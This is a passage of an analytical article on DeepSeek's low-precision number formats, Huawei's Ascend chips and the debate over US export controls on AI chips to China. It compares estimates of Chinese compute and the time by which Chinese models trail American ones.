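Software is a bigger obstacle. Most AI developers have written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to other chips takes a lot of work. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek wrote parts of its V3.2 model in TileLang, a programming language meant to work across several makers' chips. This helps Chinese developers leave Nvidia, as Luk expected, but it does so by making chips easier to interchange rather than by dividing AI into two closed systems.

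### Whether the format makes models worse

Some of Xu's readers worried about quality, and one thought that giving up so much precision "might kneecap an entire generation of models". Xu himself called the format a bold bet that could fail spectacularly.

This objection is partly wrong about where precision is lost. UE8M0 has no fraction bits, but it stores only each block's scale. The numbers in the block keep their own fraction bits, so replacing a precise scale with a power of two loses much less precision than the name suggests. The larger loss comes from using 8-bit numbers at all, which DeepSeek had already done in V3.

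Mishra and colleagues at Nvidia tested the combination by training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process), once with 16-bit numbers and once with 8-bit numbers and power-of-two scales. The two versions differed by less than 0.5 percent throughout training on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning matched.

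They did find that some training runs went wrong when the scale was rounded down. The method suggested in the 2023 standard in effect does this. In the example above, it would give a scale of 16, so 7,680 would become 480, which is over the limit of 448 and would have to be cut to fit. Rounding up instead solved the problem.

The result is reassuring for DeepSeek, though the test model was far smaller than DeepSeek's and the engineers simulated the format on Hopper chips. V3.1 itself is only a limited test of the format, because DeepSeek built it by training an existing V3 model on another 839 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a new model needs. It scored 66.0 percent on a well-known coding test, against 45.4 for an earlier version of V3. Other changes in training could have hidden some damage from the format, but there is no sign of serious damage.

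### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei's chips

Luk's January 2025 speculation looks right so far. DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026, in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. Within hours, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 chips could run V4. TrendForce reported that several Chinese chipmakers, including Cambricon, supported the model at launch, whereas support for new models on non-Nvidia chips had usually taken months. It called this a first for Chinese chips as a group, although Hugging Face records that Huawei and Cambricon had already supported an experimental version of V3.2 at its launch in 2025.

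Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek launched on Huawei first, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. Huang wanted permission to sell more chips in China, so he had a reason to sound alarmed.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has better evidence of joint work than the comment about UE8M0. V4 divides its work among many specialised parts, or "experts", spread over many chips, and the chips lose time sending data to one another. DeepSeek reduced this delay by having the chips calculate while they send data, and tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. This method made ordinary use of the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

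In the report, DeepSeek also advises chip designers on what to build. For V4-Pro, one gigabyte per second of connection speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion calculations per second, and adding more speed beyond that ratio brings little benefit. This is close to the relationship Luk and Xu described, in which a model developer guides chip design. But DeepSeek published the advice for everyone, including Nvidia, and the code it released for the new method was the CUDA version.

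It is less clear how much of V4's training ran on Huawei chips. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, drawing on Reuters, reports Huawei's narrower claim that its chips were used for part of Flash's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

"Training" can mean pre-training or post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens, and thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Post-training then refines the model, and much of it consists of generating and scoring answers, which is closer to everyday use. Cunningham notes that Huawei did not specify in its statement which kind of training its chips had done.

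Cunningham's analysis draws on a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but estimates eight or ten to one for large-scale training. He concludes that the 16,000 chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but that there is no evidence they were used to pre-train V4. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes post-training V4 models on a large Ascend system, supports the first part of that conclusion.

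The number of chips does not by itself rule out pre-training on Huawei hardware. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six calculations per active parameter per token:

6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT training chips would need about 49 days for a job two and a half times as large as V4-Pro's pre-training. At that rate, 16,000 of them could have pre-trained V4-Pro in about two months. The timing is a much bigger problem, because the 950DT was not due until late 2026. According to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, DeepSeek said at V4's launch that the service would be short of capacity until another Ascend 950 model shipped in volume later that year. The older 910C was available, but it lacks the FP8 support that DeepSeek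 relies on. DeepSeek therefore probably did most of V4's pre-training on Nvidia chips.

The best example of a large model trained on Chinese chips is LongCat 2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan. It took about as much computing to train as V4-Pro, and Meituan says it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the claim technically feasible and infers from the chips' small memory that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar. Like the newer 910C, the 910B doesn't support FP8, so if Cunningham is right, LongCat's training didn't benefit from UE8M0.

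## The race framing and the case against Luk's optimism

Many American officials and AI executives believe that the United States and China are in a race for advanced AI that one side must win. This race framing is a major reason for the export controls. In April 2024, Luk thought Chinese chipmakers might catch up, as Huawei had in telecoms. If they do, the controls will eventually fail.

### Why the hawks want controls

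The hawks' argument usually starts from "decisive strategic advantage", the idea that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could gain a lasting military and economic lead. AGI means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical 2026 history of the idea, quotes several of its supporters. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. He proposed that a group of allied countries scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

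Jordan Schneider explains why chips matter so much to this argument in ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*. AI depends on data, algorithms and hardware, and he thinks democracies have the best chance of a long-term lead in hardware, provided governments intervene aggressively. McGuire (2025), a former official who helped develop the export controls, told Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* that they were "one of the most powerful tools" the United States has in its technological competition with China.

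But some people who talk of a race oppose strict controls. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, takes a similar view. Justifying the controls therefore requires both a belief in the race and evidence that they deprive China of a lot of compute and that the lost compute matters.

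Gregory Allen makes that case in detail in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in early 2025. He claims less for the controls than some of their supporters do, writing that they can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. Even that requires the United States to prevent large-scale smuggling and to stop Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from offering a real alternative to Nvidia. Allen also rejects the theory that DeepSeek's results were propaganda and credits the company with genuine breakthroughs.

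In Allen's view, DeepSeek succeeded partly because the first controls were badly designed. The October 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed. Nvidia lowered the connection speed of finished A100 chips by blowing tiny fuses on them, left their processing power unchanged, and legally sold them to China as the A800. It followed with the H800, a similar version of the H100, and DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. Washington did not block these chips until October 2023.

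Allen gives three replies to the claim that controls made Chinese companies more inventive:

- AI companies everywhere were already trying to use chips more efficiently, because it saves money.
- The right comparison is with how far China would have got with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.
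- Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each one it sold to China would have been one fewer for buyers elsewhere, mostly in the United States.

The second reply is the most important and the hardest to test, since nobody can observe how China would have done without controls. Liang's complaint is good evidence for it, because a Chinese founder has little reason to make American policy look effective. The third reply holds only while chips are scarce, as they still were in 2026.

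Allen is equally critical of how Washington carried out the policy. Government officials told CSIS that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend processor dies for companies secretly acting for Huawei. Another failure involved high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the United States first restricted sales of advanced HBM to the whole of China in December 2024. News of the plan had leaked that August, which gave Chinese companies about four months to stock up.

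### What Luk has said about American policy

Beijing answered the December 2024 rules with its own controls on critical minerals, as The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* recounts. These minerals included gallium, which is used in radar and some specialised chips and comes almost entirely from China. That month Luk wrote a series of satirical posts about gallium to argue that the United States would gain more from rebuilding its engineering skill than from tariffs and new mines.

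Luk has a good point about gallium. Producers mostly extract it as a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so a country that wants its own supply needs refineries and people who know how to run them more than another mine. Luk had made a broader version of the argument on Manifold in April 2024, calling for the United States to bring manufacturing knowledge back from Asia. Washington has tried something like this by subsidising TSMC's factories in Arizona, while also tightening export controls. The two policies are compatible because, if controls only gain time, as Allen believes, a country still has to use that time to improve its own industry.

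Luk has also mocked the "Chinese honeypot AI" meme, which treats Chinese AI as a trap for Americans, as xenophobic and self-important. The mockery is fair when people assume that every Chinese model is a spying operation, since users can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending data to its developer. But an app that sends conversations to servers in China raises an ordinary privacy question, which people can ask without being xenophobic.

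These remarks are more about American industry than the AI race. Luk seems to think Americans worry too much about Chinese plots and too little about the skills they have lost. He doesn't say here whether advanced AI could give one country a lasting advantage, or whether Washington should keep the chip controls. Because the remarks are satirical, they are also a poor guide to what he would recommend if asked directly.

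Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) offers a much fuller critique. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues that the race has no finish line because AI develops continuously and rivals copy each advance. Even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He thinks that the contest over how widely each country uses AI is more important, and that China is doing well in it by spreading cheap, good-enough models. He would limit the controls to military and other serious threats, and open talks with Beijing on AI safety.

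Graylin's case depends on how quickly advanced AI arrives. If progress is steady, a lead of a few months matters little. Many hawks expect a "fast takeoff", in which AGI arrives suddenly and a few months could matter a great deal. Graylin also compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but one who tries alone catches nothing. The comparison holds only if neither country can build advanced AI alone, and the hawks' main fear is that one can.

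### How much compute Huawei can produce

The research group Epoch AI has estimated Huawei's position in detail. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei also makes fewer chips, and the two disadvantages multiply:

compute produced = number of chips × performance per chip

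Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. In combined performance, Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the estimates.

The main bottleneck is HBM, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Huawei has had to find memory wherever it could:

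| Huawei's estimated 2026 output | Chips | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, no HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR is a clever way around the HBM shortage. When a model processes a prompt, the chip does a lot of calculation for each piece of data it fetches, so slower memory matters less. When the model generates its answer, the chip must fetch the model's parameters again and again, and slow memory delays it. Huawei therefore built the 950PR for processing prompts and saved its HBM for the 950DT. But only 16 percent of the year's chips use Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026.

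Epoch AI also asked what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and split the gap with Nvidia into two parts:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

The ratio is about 200 to one in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 to one in 2028 (11 × 9). The first factor falls quickly because Chinese memory makers are expanding and getting better at making HBM, as Luk's theory of learning by doing would suggest. The second rises because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

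The controls also interfere with learning. Allen reported in early 2025 that only about 20 percent of the Ascend processor dies SMIC made were fully functional. A shortage of American inspection and measuring tools kept SMIC from raising that share, because engineers learn from production only if they can see what went wrong. Low output also gave them fewer chances to learn.

Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips in one system to make up for their individual weakness. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, and will practise on millions of phone chips before trying the method on Ascend in 2030. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it moves as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's B300. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward parts of its plan. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) took the new schedule into account and still expected Huawei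 to remain about four years behind until 2030.

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested a "very aggressive" assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. This fits Luk's complaint that Western analysts underrate Chinese companies, although many of those chips contained TSMC processors and Korean memory. The council calculated that even on the aggressive assumption, Huawei would have only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. That conclusion has held up better than the public estimates of Huawei's production.

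Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, forecast how many AI chips China would acquire from all sources in 2026. He expected the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s, with a 90 percent chance that the total would fall between 150,000 and 600,000. About 60 percent would be legally imported Nvidia H200s and 25 percent would be Ascends made in China. Smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad would account for the rest. For comparison, one campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Texas will hold the equivalent of more than 300,000 B300s.

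The mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips seems to have turned out differently than Grunewald expected. Washington allowed H200 sales, but Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval to buy them. In spring 2026 Graylin cited remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any. Huawei appears to be making more than Grunewald expected. A B300 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone equals about 350,000 B300s. The 950PR probably explains part of the difference, because Grunewald expected a shortage of HBM to limit Chinese production. The total may still fall within his range, with Huawei supplying much of what he expected from Nvidia.

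### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The gap between models is far smaller than the gap in compute. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between models by finding the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

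Kimi was only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, but the gap then grew by a day for each day without a better Chinese release. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at launch and the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so the trend in these releases favours China. Other estimates are less favourable. Mozilla put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to nine months. All these comparisons may understate the gap, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

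The model gap is so small partly because Chinese developers use a lot of compute that Huawei did not make. They own Nvidia chips from earlier years, and large companies have increasingly bought export-controlled B300s directly, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language news. They also rent chips abroad. Grunewald noted that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was reportedly Oracle's largest customer. He said their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s. His forecast of what China would acquire that year left out rented chips, and at that size this cluster alone would equal more than three-quarters of the forecast total.

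Catching up is also cheaper than leading, because a developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Allen thinks the evidence that DeepSeek did this is quite strong, because its early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. Graylin replies that most labs distil one another's models, and that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. Graylin is right that copying cannot explain all of China's progress. But to the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, they need American companies to stay ahead and keep their models accessible.

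Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. DeepSeek had to temporarily stop accepting new users in early 2025, and Allen thinks it probably lacked the compute. As companies run many AI agents, a shortage of chips will limit how much work Chinese AI can do, even if each model is nearly as good. Allen predicted that the controls would have their greatest effect in later years, as American companies increased their compute tenfold or more. Raschka's figures do not yet show that effect, but they measure the quality of the models rather than how much work they can do.

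Price is China's clearest advantage. Graylin reported that Chinese models from early 2026 came within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, a CSIS analysis, Williams (2026) warned that America's bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Low prices do not mean that China has plenty of compute, since an American company can run a Chinese model such as Kimi on Nvidia chips.

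Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees another strength in China's dozens of capable developers, because the United States cannot win simply by outdoing one of them. But these developers divide a limited supply of chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, listed this fragmentation among the reasons Chinese chips were insufficient for training the largest models.

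### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

Graylin argues that the controls have "clearly accelerated" China's own chip industry, though he accepts that they have also limited it in the short term. The controls removed foreign competition, which gave Chinese companies customers they might not otherwise have won. Chinese suppliers' share of China's chipmaking equipment market rose from 10 to 21 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to ETO's digest. In autumn 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the home market, Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

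A large market share is a poor measure of success when chips are scarce. Amanda Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. In September Huawei said it could not meet demand at home and was limiting sales abroad, according to a Reuters report relayed by Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026). For now, the shortage makes it hard for China to export its chips along with its models.

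Beijing also wanted to replace American technology even before the 2022 controls. Allen writes that the Communist Party had already ordered government agencies and many state companies to do so within three years, and that Huawei planned to have TSMC make an AI chip for that market in 2020. American restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC that year, which delayed a Chinese competitor and let Nvidia take the business. Beijing's reluctance to approve the H200 also counts against Sacks's argument, since it suggests that China would have tried to end its dependence on American chips even if Washington had kept allowing their sale.

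The controls may do more to help Huawei's software, which depends more on demanding users than on advanced factories. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to run their models on Ascend, they find faults that Huawei can fix, and the improved software attracts more developers. Nvidia built much of its own lead this way. The cycle has barely begun at Huawei, whose software is still years behind Nvidia's, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.
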